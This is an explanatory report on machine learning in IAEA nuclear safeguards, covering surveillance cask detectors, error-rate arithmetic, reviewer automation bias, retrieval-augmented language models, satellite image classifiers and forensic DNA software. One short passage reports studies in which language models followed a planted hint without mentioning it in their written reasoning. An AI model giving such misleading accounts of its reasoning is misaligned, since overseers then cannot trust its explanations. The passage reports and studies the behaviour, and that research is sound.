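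The IAEA has developed machine-learning models for surveillance review with American national laboratories. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, describe one network that finds casks in single images and another that uses short video clips to detect when a cask enters or leaves a pool. They planned to run the models as images arrived at headquarters, so that the results would be ready when an inspector opened the file.

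By 2024, the agency had trained models to follow casks from the ponds to dry storage at power plants with Canadian-designed CANDU reactors, where footage is particularly burdensome to review. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) reports that in tests the models detected relevant activity far more accurately than motion detection did. The new review software displays the activity the models flag and can fill in a report template with a list of events, which inspectors then analyse and interpret. The template saves typing, but inspectors then start from the program's list rather than from the footage.

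Casks and buildings differ between plants, and confidentiality rules limit the sharing of pictures, so a single model for all facilities is hard to train. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a tool that trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest. A large vision model already trained on other images turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a small classifier learns which lists go with relevant activity in that area. Six of the paper's sixteen authors work at the IAEA, and the inspectorates have tested the tool.

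Inspectors supply the labels. To save them time, the tool selects the pictures whose labels would improve the classifier most and copies labels to similar pictures, which can also spread mistakes. Each camera has its own model and therefore its own error rate, so a good result in one hall is weak evidence of how well the tool will perform in another.

The newest tools need less training for each site. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that represents pictures and text in the same way, so a reviewer can type a description and find the pictures that fit it best. This makes searching easier, but the reviewer still has to think of what to search for. The team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, ran an object detector overnight on pictures from a training exercise and showed participants the results on the last day.

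Inspectorates are moving from trials to regular use. Euratom is installing the tool across the EU, with one model per camera. *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026* (2026), the programme for the IAEA's November meeting, lists the deployment of artificial intelligence among the planned topics.

Almost all the footage available for training shows ordinary work, because the IAEA has few if any pictures of someone diverting nuclear material. A model can therefore learn to recognize casks but not diversions. It finds the cask, and an inspector checks whether the state declared the transfer. A cask detector might miss someone carrying material out through a side door in an unfamiliar container.

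Developers could instead train a model on a hall's normal routine and have it flag anything unusual. The experts at the IAEA's January 2025 workshop suggested exploring whether models that handle both text and images could detect unexpected movements. At the 2020 workshop, Saimir Baci, drawing on experience with self-driving cars, explained that algorithms struggle to tell an odd event from a change in the routine. For example, a model might flag every trip a plant's new forklift makes until someone retrains the model.

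### What the published scores measure

The best-known figure for the IAEA's cask detector is a "mean average precision" of 92.9%, which Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues measured on 475 surveillance pictures. A reader could easily take this to mean that the detector finds 92.9% of casks, but the score combines two different measures:

precision = boxes drawn around real casks ÷ all boxes drawn

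recall = casks found ÷ all casks in the pictures

In an invented example, a set of pictures contains 100 casks. With a strict threshold, the detector draws 80 boxes, all of them correct, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 80%. With a looser threshold, it draws 120 boxes and finds 98 casks, so precision falls to 82% and recall rises to 98%. Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall, and mean average precision is the average of that figure over the types of object.

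The score is useful for comparing detectors, but an inspector who wants to know how many casks the program will miss needs its recall for the specific camera and threshold in use.

Euratom's result is easier to understand. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reports that its tool cut the events for manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11, while "still spotting everything that matters". The announcement gives no miss rate. Even if inspectors had checked all 700 events and found that the 11 were exactly the relevant ones, this result alone would show, with 95% confidence, only that the tool misses less than about 24% of relevant events. A tool that misses 24% would still have a 5% chance of catching all 11. The inspectorates' longer testing may support a much lower miss rate.

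### Why most flags would be false

As in the speed-camera example, even a very accurate program produces mostly false flags when real events are rare. Suppose that 1,400 cameras, about as many as the agency maintains, each take a picture every ten minutes:

1,400 cameras × 144 pictures a day × 365 days ≈ 73.6 million pictures a year

Suppose also that 100 of these pictures show a real event, and that the program correctly flags 95 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the pictures that show no event. These rates are invented, and real cameras use different intervals.

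| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No event | 73,584 | 73,510,316 | 73,583,900 |
| Total | 73,679 | 73,510,321 | 73,584,000 |

Only about one flag in 775 is real, even though the program classifies 99.9% of all pictures correctly. If the agency treated flags as findings, those findings would almost always be wrong.

The same program would be excellent for choosing which pictures people should look at. It raises about one false flag a week per camera. If an inspector needs 15 seconds to dismiss each one, dismissing them all takes about 307 hours a year. Looking at every picture for one second would take more than 20,000 hours a year, or the working time of about 12 people.

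### Why missed events matter more

A false alarm does not affect the agency's conclusion once an inspector has dismissed it, but a missed event does, because it leaves a file that looks the same as one from a facility where nothing happened.

As in the search for secret plants, the value of finding nothing depends on the detection rate. An inspector might initially put the chance of an undeclared transfer at 1 in 100. A review that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 1 in 2,000 if the program catches 95% of such transfers, but only to about 1 in 200 if it catches half. The false-alarm rate does not affect these figures, provided inspectors correctly dismiss the false flags.

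The example counts every event as a single picture, which may make the program look worse than it is. A cask that stays in view for an hour appears in about six pictures, and the program needs to recognise it in only one of them. If the program missed 30% of cask pictures and the misses were independent, it would miss all six less than once in a thousand times. But all six pictures show the same cask in the same poor light, so a program that misses it in the first may well miss it in the rest.

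The agency can also lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. If this raised the number of real pictures caught from 95 to 99 and the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, inspectors would have to dismiss about 736,000 false flags, which would take around 3,070 hours a year at 15 seconds each. That is a lot of work to catch four more pictures, although the agency might find it worthwhile if one of them showed a diversion. But only one flag in about 7,400 would be real, and a person who has dismissed thousands of false flags in a row may stop looking carefully.

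### How a model's mistakes affect the reviewer

People who work with a program do not always correct its mistakes. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2022) summarises a series of safeguards experiments on this by researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

Most of the participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In one task they looked for a letter T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars, all grey on a cloudy grey background. They saw one picture at a time and pressed a button to say whether it contained a T. In some conditions, boxes marked supposed targets. The researchers placed the boxes themselves instead of using a real model, so they could set how often this aid was right, from 50% to 95% of the time.

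Without the aid's boxes, participants answered 79% of the pictures correctly. The boxes improved accuracy even when the aid was right only half the time, and more accurate aids helped more. But as the aid improved, participants answered faster and noticed fewer of its remaining mistakes. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which the aid made only one kind of mistake, either marking a wrong shape or leaving a real target unmarked.

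Participants had the most trouble with unmarked targets. They could check a box just by looking inside it, but they had to search the whole picture to find a target that had no box. In a baseline experiment without boxes, participants missed the target in 28% of the pictures that contained one. When the aid failed to mark targets, they often missed more than half of them. Many evidently took the absence of a box as a reason not to search.

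A person with a good aid can still do better than a person alone. Suppose the aid marks 95% of targets, and the participant accepts all of these but overlooks 60% of the unmarked ones. Together they miss 3% of all targets, compared with 28% for unaided participants. The value for safeguards depends on which targets they miss. The agency gains a lot if the misses are random, but if they are mostly objects that someone has disguised, the average miss rate is a poor guide to performance in the cases that matter most.

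A second task was closer to safeguards work. Participants decided whether photographs showed a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide, curved kind that many people associate with nuclear power plants. The aid was right 80% of the time. Online participants did worse when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid. Correct outputs helped a small group of nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia, and wrong outputs did not harm their performance.

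The experts' results are encouraging for the IAEA, because its inspectors know what a cask looks like. But only a few experts took part, and Gastelum and colleagues expect that safeguards experts will sometimes face unfamiliar equipment and then decide more like novices. Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting thresholds so that models miss fewer targets and produce more false alarms, though not so many that people start to ignore the alarms.

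A flag in the wrong place can also mislead trained staff. *Science Security* (2025), from the Swiss research centre CASRA, reports a test of 112 trained airport screeners on realistic X-ray images of cabin baggage, in which software marked possible explosives. The screeners detected fewer knives when the software raised a false alarm elsewhere in the bag. CASRA recommends that screeners inspect the whole image after an alarm. An inspector reviewing footage of a reactor hall could similarly check and dismiss a flag on a harmless trolley, then overlook a cask at the edge of the same picture.

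All these experiments probably understate the risk for camera footage in one respect, because a person looked at every picture. If a program passes 11 events to an inspector and leaves 689 unopened, the inspector cannot notice a cask missed in those 689.

### What attribution maps can explain

Developers often try to explain an image model with an attribution map, a coloured overlay highlighting the pixels that most influenced the output. One way to make such a map is to cover a small patch of the picture with grey, run the model again and note how far the score falls. The developer repeats this for every patch and colours each one by the size of the drop. For example, if a picture scores 0.97 for "cask", covering the cask might lower the score to 0.20, while covering a warning lamp might lower it only to 0.96. Other methods use the model's internal numbers to calculate how much a tiny change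 in each pixel would alter the score.

Such a map can show that a model relies on the wrong part of an image. If the lamp on the crane is always lit during cask transfers, a model might learn to recognise the lamp instead of the cask. It would score well on past footage but miss a transfer with the lamp switched off. If the map highlighted the lamp, the developers could notice the problem before an inspector relied on the model.

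Some maps are unreliable, however. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, step by step. This destroys what the network has learned, so an accurate map should change completely. Some methods produced maps that did change, but maps from others, including the popular guided backpropagation, stayed much the same. These maps mainly traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge-finding program would. A viewer could have found them convincing even though they showed little about how the network reached its answer.

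*Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) reports another weakness. Changes to images that people could not see altered the attribution maps substantially, even though the network still gave the same answer. If a state disputed a map, the agency would have to show that the method used to produce it passes tests like these.

Covering patches of an image comes closer to an explanation that others can test, because anyone with the image and the model can cover the same patch and compare the scores. The method still shows only where the relevant pixels are, so a map that highlights a cask does not show whether the model responded to the cask's shape, colour or position beside the pond.

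An inspector hardly needs the map when the model flags a picture, because the cask is visible in the picture. The map would be more useful for a picture in which the model missed a cask, but someone would first have to find that picture among the millions the model did not flag.

### Flags that people can confirm and silences that nobody checks

Suppose a program flags six pictures of a cask leaving a pond on 3 May, and the state declared no transfer that day. The agency can show the pictures to the state and, if necessary, to the Board. Nobody would need to know how the program works, because the pictures themselves are the evidence. Governors could follow them as easily as they followed the satellite photographs of Yongbyon in 1993. The state might answer that the cask was empty or that the camera's clock was wrong, and inspectors could investigate both claims.

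If the program flags nothing in the footage from March to September, the agency may conclude that no cask left the pond during that time. That conclusion depends on how often the program misses casks, which inspectors cannot determine by reviewing only the images it flags. The inspector who draws the conclusion will have seen almost none of the footage behind it.

The inspected state is also unlikely to object when the model flags nothing, because that benefits the state. If it had something to hide, it might even try to keep the model from flagging anything. The operator knows where the cameras are, controls what happens in front of them and can learn from inspectors' questions what they have noticed. Workers could cover a cask with a tarpaulin or use a type of container that was not in the model's training data. The model could therefore miss deliberate diversions at a far higher rate than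 the one measured on ordinary transfers.

The agency could check whether the program misses transfers in several ways. The easiest is to compare the flags with the state's declarations. If the state declared twelve transfers and the program flagged ten, it missed two, unless those two never took place. Inspectors could also ask the operator to stage transfers with an empty cask, without telling the reviewers when. If the program caught all of 59 staged transfers, the agency could be 95% confident that the program misses fewer than 5% of transfers like those. Neither method tests whether the program would flag a disguised cask.

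Random checks of unflagged pictures would reveal a program that has stopped working properly, for example because someone has moved a camera. But they are a poor way to find rare misses, as they are with rejected documents. If 73.5 million unflagged pictures included five real events, inspectors would have to open about 33 million pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them.

Other instruments offer better protection against missed events because their errors have different causes. A tarpaulin may hide a cask from a camera, but a radiation detector at the door would still register the spent fuel, and a broken seal on the pond's gate would still be broken. If the detector has recorded nothing and the seal is intact, inspectors have evidence that the model was right to flag nothing, and others can check that evidence without relying on the model.

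## Language models and image classifiers for open sources and satellite pictures

The agency can go back to its own camera footage, but it has no archive of everything people have published about a state's nuclear work. It collects what its programs find on the web, and an automatic ranking then affects which items an analyst reads.

### Sorting publications, trade data and news

The agency's Open Source Information System continuously copies material from web sources, including scientific papers, news, government records, trade databases and social media. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes how analysts review and tag the items and keep a library of the relevant ones. Safeguards staff also receive a newsletter of highlights every working day, according to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*.

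Analysts search for scientific papers by keyword, which misses papers that use different terms. The agency has therefore built prototypes that rank new documents by likely relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as enrichment or reprocessing. Trade data need similar sorting. A customs record for vacuum pumps could concern a food factory or an enrichment plant, and analysts need the buyer, the model number and the other orders to judge which is more likely.

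In August 2025, the IAEA reported progress in using machine learning to collect and process information, with analysts still validating the items. It had also introduced a chatbot for safeguards staff, built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word). The chatbot runs offline on the agency's own computers, and the agency presented it as a tool for administrative support. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) sets out a wider plan, called SGAi, to find further uses for artificial intelligence and write rules for them. Separately, the agency wants to process information in many languages more efficiently, including on a secure network with no outside connection.

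### How a retrieval system writes a summary

A language model on its own can use only its training data and whatever the user types in. Parada and colleagues suggest that the agency could get around this with retrieval-augmented generation. Hagen, Mothe and colleagues divide the method into two phases: a search system finds relevant documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them. A typical system for an analyst would work like this:

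1. A program splits every document in the library into passages of perhaps 200 words.
2. An *embedding model* turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The analyst types a question, and the same model turns the question into numbers too.
4. The system compares the question with the passages and picks the closest ones, perhaps five.
5. The language model receives the question and the five passages, and writes a summary with a reference after each statement.

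A common measure of closeness multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the question is (0.6, 0.8), one passage is (0.8, 0.6) and another is (1, 0), then:

closeness of the first passage = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

closeness of the second passage = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

The system ranks the first passage higher. Anyone with the two lists can repeat this sum, but it is hard to explain why the embedding model gave a passage those numbers.

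Retrieval is attractive for safeguards because an analyst can follow a reference back to a document. In *RADIANT-LLM*, Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2026) present a retrieval system for nuclear engineering for much the same reason. They argue that safety analysis needs knowledge people can trace, and that ordinary language models invent details in specialised nuclear subjects.

The agency would also have to choose which documents the system may search. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between a selected collection and the open web as a trade-off between trust and coverage. A collection that analysts have checked is harder to fill with false stories, but it will almost always lack new leads because analysts have not yet added them.

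### Where the summary can go wrong

The search may return the wrong passages. Suppose a paper says on one page that a laboratory bought centrifuges and on the next that they were for separating cream. If the program splits the text between the pages, it may retrieve the first passage without the second. The system also returns the five closest passages even when nothing in the library answers the question. The experts at the IAEA workshop in January 2025 called this general problem "Knowing When You Don't Know".

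Place names also cause trouble, since a report about a laboratory in Tripoli may concern Libya or Lebanon. Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* describes tests of how well language models identify locations in open-source text. Ambiguous names, vague descriptions and misinformation made this difficult, and the team tried to correct the outputs with authoritative geographical data.

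Even when given the right passages, the language model may add something that none of them contains. The workshop experts considered such invented statements "an inevitable feature" of current generative models, because these models produce likely text without a separate step to check whether it is true. Parada and colleagues write that retrieval can at least partly reduce the problem.

In the third kind of failure, which is harder to spot, the summary cites a real document that does not support its statement. A reference makes a statement look checked, so a busy reader may be less likely to open the document. *Trustworthy and responsible retrieval augmented systems* (2026), a session programme from the European Conference on Information Retrieval, includes a paper on detecting these "citation hallucinations".

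Small error rates add up over a long summary. Suppose that 5% of references fail to support their statements and that the errors are independent. A summary with 20 references then has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad one:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An analyst can catch bad references and most invented statements by opening all 20 documents, which takes far less time than searching the library by hand. But checking references won't reveal relevant documents that the search failed to retrieve.

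The agency would have to measure these errors on its own system. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026), from the UN's computing centre (UNICC), examines a system that uses World Bank documents to answer questions. It treats the system's safety as dependent on how the language model, the search and the surrounding software work together. Published test scores for the language model alone would therefore be of little use to the agency, which would have to repeat its own tests whenever it replaced a component.

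### Why the same question can produce different answers

Two laboratories with duplicate samples from Yongbyon could compare their measurements within a known margin of error. A language model's output is less certain because the model can produce different summaries when given the same question twice.

The first is deliberate randomness. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

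probability of a word = e^(score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) for all words

*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the program must choose between "suggests", with a score of 2.0, and "shows", with a score of 1.5. At a temperature of 1, it picks "suggests" 62% of the time and "shows" 38% of the time. At 0.5, the split is 73% to 27%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking "suggests" approaches 100%. The choice of word matters in a safeguards summary because "the paper shows" is a stronger claim than "the paper suggests".

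Setting the temperature to zero stops a language model from picking words at random, but small numerical differences remain. Computers round after each step of a long sum, so the order of the steps can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Different chips split sums differently, and the same chip may do so when it is handling more requests. If two words have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. If this happened once in every 1,000 words, about a quarter of 300-word summaries would change.

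Rounding also affects the search. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports that numerical precision shifts the numbers an embedding model produces, which it calls "embedding drift". For example, two passages with closeness scores of 0.8124 and 0.8121 tie if the computer keeps only three decimals, and one of them may then fall below the cut-off. In the paper's tests, standard search methods, including ones that spread the work over several machines, could return exactly the same passages on every run. However, common software settings meant to force identical results sometimes had no visible effect on modern embedding models.

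Updates are a bigger problem. When a supplier replaces a language model, any answer may change, even if the user has fixed the temperature. Retraining a relevance-ranking model can also change the order of the items it ranks. If an analyst reads only the top 200, an item ranked 190th may drop to 210th after retraining, and the analyst will no longer see it.

Finally, the collection of documents changes as the agency's library grows daily and web pages move or disappear. The same question about a research institute may retrieve five passages today and five different ones next year, simply because the institute has published more.

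*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compares how much searching and writing each contribute to variation in the answers of a large working system, the discussion site Reddit's search tool, which answers questions by drawing on users' posts. Repeated runs of the same question had a median overlap in sources of 0.60, where 1 means identical. Most repeats returned either exactly the same sources or very different ones. When the sources were identical, the text usually was too, so nearly all the variation came from the search.

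The results were less consistent for small communities, where pairs of runs returned identical sources 24.6% of the time, against 41.8% in the main set. The text there was nearly identical in 74.8% of pairs with the same sources, but in only 0.01% of pairs with different sources. This is a bad sign for safeguards, because a useful lead is more likely to come from an obscure technical journal than from a popular topic.

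These figures may not carry over to the agency, whose library is more orderly than Reddit and whose staff could freeze it before a test. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) states that its conclusions cover only the configuration it tested. Its stability tests used one embedding model, one language model, 500 questions and only three random starting points per group.

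### What to keep for a rerun years later

The Board found Syria non-compliant over a building destroyed almost four years earlier, and the agency was still investigating it in 2026. If software helps select the evidence in such a case, someone may need to repeat the search a decade later. Each cause of variation calls for a different record:

| Cause | Possible effect on a rerun | What the agency would need to keep |
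|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Different wording or strength of claim | The temperature and the number that started the random sequence |
| Rounding | A few changed words or ranks | Software versions, type of chip and number format |
| Model updates | Any part of the output | The complete files of the embedding model and the language model |
| Changing documents | Different sources | A dated copy of the library and the rules for splitting it into passages |

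Storage is a minor difficulty. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If each of the 140 million open-source items the agency collected in 2018 contained 10 kilobytes of text, the year's collection would need about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk.

Losing access to the model is a more serious difficulty. If the agency rented a model over the internet, it could record its questions and the answers, but it could not rerun them if the supplier withdrew the model. An offline chatbot like the one the agency introduced in 2025 avoids this problem because it runs from files that staff can archive. The agency gives data privacy as a reason for working offline, and reproducibility is an equally good reason.

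The chips used in 2026 may be hard to find in 2036, so even a complete archive might not reproduce every word. The agency could decide in advance what counts as the same result. A sensible test for a search is whether the same documents appear above the cut-off, and for a summary, whether each claim has the same source and is stated as strongly. The archive should also hold the original passages and answer, so that an auditor can judge the summary without rerunning the model.

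A system that misreads "cream centrifuge" as "gas centrifuge" may do so every time, so getting the same result from a rerun would not show that the result was right. To test for such errors, the agency could give the same documents to analysts or to a different model. Two language models are a weaker check than two laboratories, because they may have learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

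### Whether written reasoning explains an output

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. If asked why it ranked a paper highly, a model might write that the paper describes a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges and that the institute has declared no enrichment work. This looks like the explanation a state or a governor would want, and it is much easier to follow than a list of the model's internal numbers.

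A language model's written reasoning explains its ranking, in the sense used for safeguards evidence, only if the stated reasons produced the ranking. Researchers have tested this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. In experiments published in 2025, models often switched to the hinted answer but did not mention the hint in their written reasoning. Models in 2026 can also solve many problems with little or no written reasoning, so the text may leave out even more of what led to the answer.

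An analyst could run a similar test on the paper about steel by deleting the sentence about the steel and ranking the paper again. If the rank hardly changes, the steel was not the main reason for it, even if the model wrote that it was. Perhaps the name of the institute or the country had more influence, and a state would have good grounds to object to that. The test resembles covering part of a picture to see whether an image classifier still recognises a cask.

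A model's written argument for flagging a paper can be useful even if it does not describe what happened inside the model. Suppose the argument says that the paper describes a steel used in centrifuges and that the institute has not declared enrichment work. An engineer can check the first claim and an inspector can check the second. If both are true, the agency has a reason to ask a question. The written arguments are less useful for papers the model ranked low, because nobody will read thousands of them and a plausible reason for rejecting a paper could hide the real cause.

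Simpler programs can give complete explanations. The workshop experts advised the agency to consider smaller, more transparent models for finding and classifying text. One such program adds up a fixed weight for each word. With invented weights, it might start at −2 and add 1.5 for "centrifuge" and 1.2 for "fluoride", but subtract 1.8 for "milk". A standard formula turns the total into a probability:

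probability of relevance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

A paper containing "centrifuge" and "fluoride" has a total of 0.7, which gives a probability of 67%, while one containing "centrifuge" and "milk" has a total of −2.3, which gives 9%. The state could recalculate both figures and dispute any weight. However, like a keyword search, this program misses papers that describe a centrifuge in other words. The agency could run both kinds of program and have analysts read the items on which they disagree.

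### Classifying satellite pictures from few examples

The agency's satellite imagery unit began work in 2002. It acquired 556 images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to Parada and colleagues. Xinhua reported more than 2,800 for 2025, about five times the 2017 total. Analysts use the pictures to check site maps, look for undeclared construction and see whether a facility is running, for example from the vapour above its cooling towers. They can now choose pictures directly from a supplier's online catalogue. The agency's plans for 2022–2023 included software to help them choose and to compare site maps with pictures automatically.

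The most direct use of software is change detection, which compares two pictures of the same place. Schneeweiss and colleagues list it among the tools the agency is developing. The two pictures must line up almost perfectly. If one is shifted by a metre, the edge of every building seems to have moved. Shadows, snow and crops also change when nothing has been built. But once the program has marked a new roof, an analyst can see the roof in the picture, just as they can see a cask in camera footage.

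A classifier attempts the harder task of recognising what kind of facility a picture shows. *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (Pritt and Chern, 2020) describes one that sorts high-resolution pictures into 63 types of objects and facilities. It combines several image networks with others that use data recorded alongside each picture. Using these data can raise accuracy, but if they include the location, a classifier could learn to associate certain facilities with certain countries, and a state's location might then count as evidence against it.

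As with the cask detector, an inspector would need the classifier's miss rate rather than its overall accuracy. If 50 of 10,000 test pictures show nuclear facilities, a classifier that misses all 50 and labels the rest correctly is still 99.5% accurate.

Few pictures are available for measuring that rate. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a search for pictures of nuclear power plants using Google's satellite archive and other web tools. After removing poor-quality images, the researchers had 202 pictures of 185 plants. A classifier trained on these pictures, with a fifth of the plants held back for testing, would be tested on only 37 plants. A perfect score would show, with 95% confidence, only that the classifier misses fewer than about 8% of similar plants.

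The test would also have to keep all pictures of a plant in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the classifier could succeed by matching the shape of the river beside a plant it was trained on.

Power plants are the easy case for an image classifier because they are large and nobody hides them. Examples of more suspicious sites are scarce, according to Parada and colleagues, because the pictures are sensitive, there are few historical cases, and a state could choose among many routes to a weapon. Experts also have to label each picture by hand. The building at Dair Alzour drew its cooling water from a river, and Syria appears to have disguised the building's shape. A classifier that had learned to look for cooling towers and familiar reactor buildings could easily have missed it.

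Resolution is another limit. *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (2021) investigates whether free, medium-resolution pictures are good enough to tell types of power plant apart. These pictures cover the world often, so they suit a wide search. But a building 50 metres long spans only five pixels when each pixel covers 10 metres, compared with about 167 when each covers 30 centimetres.

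Developers can get more examples by choosing a different question, such as whether a nuclear facility is operating. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) refers to earlier work that used neural networks to infer this. A power reactor photographed once a week for ten years provides about 520 pictures, and its electricity output shows whether it was operating in each one. That makes validation much easier, although a result from power reactors might not apply to a research reactor that supplies no electricity.

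Developers can also make artificial pictures. Researchers used the 202 images to adapt a text-to-image program, and the work with game engines produced imagery for a verification exercise. Artificial pictures can vary the weather, season and layout. But a developer who has never seen a disguised reactor can only guess what one looks like, so a model that scores well on artificial pictures may not do as well on real ones. The workshop experts therefore advised the agency to test the benefit of artificial data in real conditions and to build its own benchmarks for satellite pictures.

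The same technology can produce forgeries. Parada and colleagues point out that a state could use one to hide its own work or to accuse a rival. They cite an older case in which a Swedish agency altered aerial photographs to cover a government organisation's headquarters with trees and fields. North Korea called the American pictures of Yongbyon fake in 1993, and a similar charge would be more plausible today. The IAEA's best answer is to order its own picture from a separate supplier, as it did with the radar image of Dair Alzour.

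### From a model's output to a sentence in a Board report

A hypothetical state with an additional protocol has declared no work with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. The agency's software collects a conference paper on valve corrosion from one of the state's research institutes. A relevance model ranks the paper 12th among the day's items, and a language model summarises it as a report on the institute's tests of valves with enriched uranium hexafluoride.

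An analyst opens the paper and finds that it describes a test with 50 grams of uranium hexafluoride but does not mention enrichment, so the analyst deletes that word, which the language model had invented. From then on, the paper is the evidence, just as it would be if a colleague had found it in a library.

A change-detection program has also marked a new building at the institute. The analyst compares the two pictures with the state's site map and sees that the building is missing from it. The state evaluation group decides that the two items together justify asking the state about them. The state replies that a partner institute abroad carried out the test and that the building is used for storage.

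Inspectors visit and ask the head of the laboratory where the gas came from and where it is now. They also take swipe samples in the new building, and laboratories find particles of natural uranium in them. The state then admits the test and corrects its declaration. The Director General reports to the Board: "The Agency found particles of natural uranium at a location where the State had declared no nuclear material. The State has since acknowledged an experiment with 50 grams of uranium hexafluoride."

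Neither sentence depends on a model, because the analyst read the paper and looked at the pictures. Even if the state proved that the model's ranking was arbitrary and its summary wrong, that would not disprove the presence of the particles.

The report might then make a different kind of claim: "The Agency has found no indication of other undeclared nuclear activities in the State." That conclusion depends on everything the software ranked too low for anyone to read. The institute may have published a second paper, about connecting centrifuges, in a language the relevance model handles badly, so that the paper ranked 900th and nobody opened it. A neighbouring state may have done the same valve test and published it only in that language, in which case it will never be asked about it. The finding about the first state's valve test would be correct, but that state could fairly complain of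 unequal treatment.

The selection would matter even more if the state had refused the visit. The Secretariat could report the refusal without relying on a model, but its view of what had happened in the building would rest on the paper, the pictures and whatever else the analysts had seen.

The IAEA report of May 2025 records that the Board asked in November 2024 for an assessment of Iran "based on all information available". An item ranked 900th is available only in the sense that it is on a server in Vienna, because the people who write the assessment do not know it exists.

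## What courts and the test-ban organisation require of algorithmic evidence

The safeguards texts do not settle when a program's output can help prove a case against a state. Criminal courts and the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban have more experience with this problem. Courts hear evidence from software that interprets mixtures of DNA, and the test-ban organisation uses a statistical program to find earthquakes and explosions.

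### How software weighs a mixed DNA sample

Forensic laboratories typically examine about 20 places in the genome where people differ. At each place a person has two versions of the DNA, one from each parent, which laboratories label with numbers. An instrument shows the versions in a sample as peaks on a chart. If the DNA comes from one person, an analyst can compare the peaks with a suspect's by eye. In a mixture the peaks overlap, some are too small to detect, and many combinations of people could explain the chart.

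More than a dozen programs now do this work, according to *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*. They all express the weight of the evidence as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same results if an unknown person contributed instead

Suppose, with invented figures, that a sample contains DNA from a victim and one other person. At one place the chart shows versions 10, 11 and 13. The victim has 10 and 11, and the suspect inherited 13 from both parents. If the suspect was the other person, the chart should look exactly like this, so the probability is 1. An unknown person would produce the same chart with the pair 13 and 13, 13 and 10, or 13 and 11. If version 10 makes up 20% of all versions in the population, version 11 makes up 30% and version 13 makes up 10%, the chance that a random person has one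 of these pairs is:

0.1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.11

The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.11, or about 9. Five independent places like this one would give a ratio of about 62,000. The ratio multiplies the odds a court would have given before seeing the DNA, just as each clue about the building at Dair Alzour multiplied the odds that it was a reactor. The ratio is not itself the probability that the suspect contributed. Geneticists can measure how common each version is, but nobody could do the same for cooling pipes at missile factories.

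The result becomes much less certain when a peak may be missing. Suppose the suspect has 13 and 14, but the chart shows no 14. The suspect can have contributed only if the instrument failed to detect the 14, which happens when there is very little DNA. If *d* is the chance of missing a version, the ratio is:

likelihood ratio = d ÷ (0.11 + 0.08 × d)

The last term covers unknown people who also have an undetected version. If *d* is 10%, the ratio is 0.85, so the results are slightly more probable if someone else contributed. If *d* is 1%, the ratio is 0.09, so they are 11 times as probable if someone else contributed. Across four such places, the same chart is about twice as probable if someone else contributed, assuming *d* is 10%, and about 15,000 times as probable assuming *d* is 1%.

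### Two programs, one drug package

Something similar happened in a federal drug case in California, where a laboratory tested two drug packages for DNA at the defendant's request. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023), the makers of the program TrueAllele, describe the case in a commentary. TrueAllele and its main competitor, STRmix, both favoured the conclusion that the defendant had not contributed to one of the samples. But Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reports that STRmix favoured it by a factor of 24 and TrueAllele by between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on which population supplied the allele frequencies.

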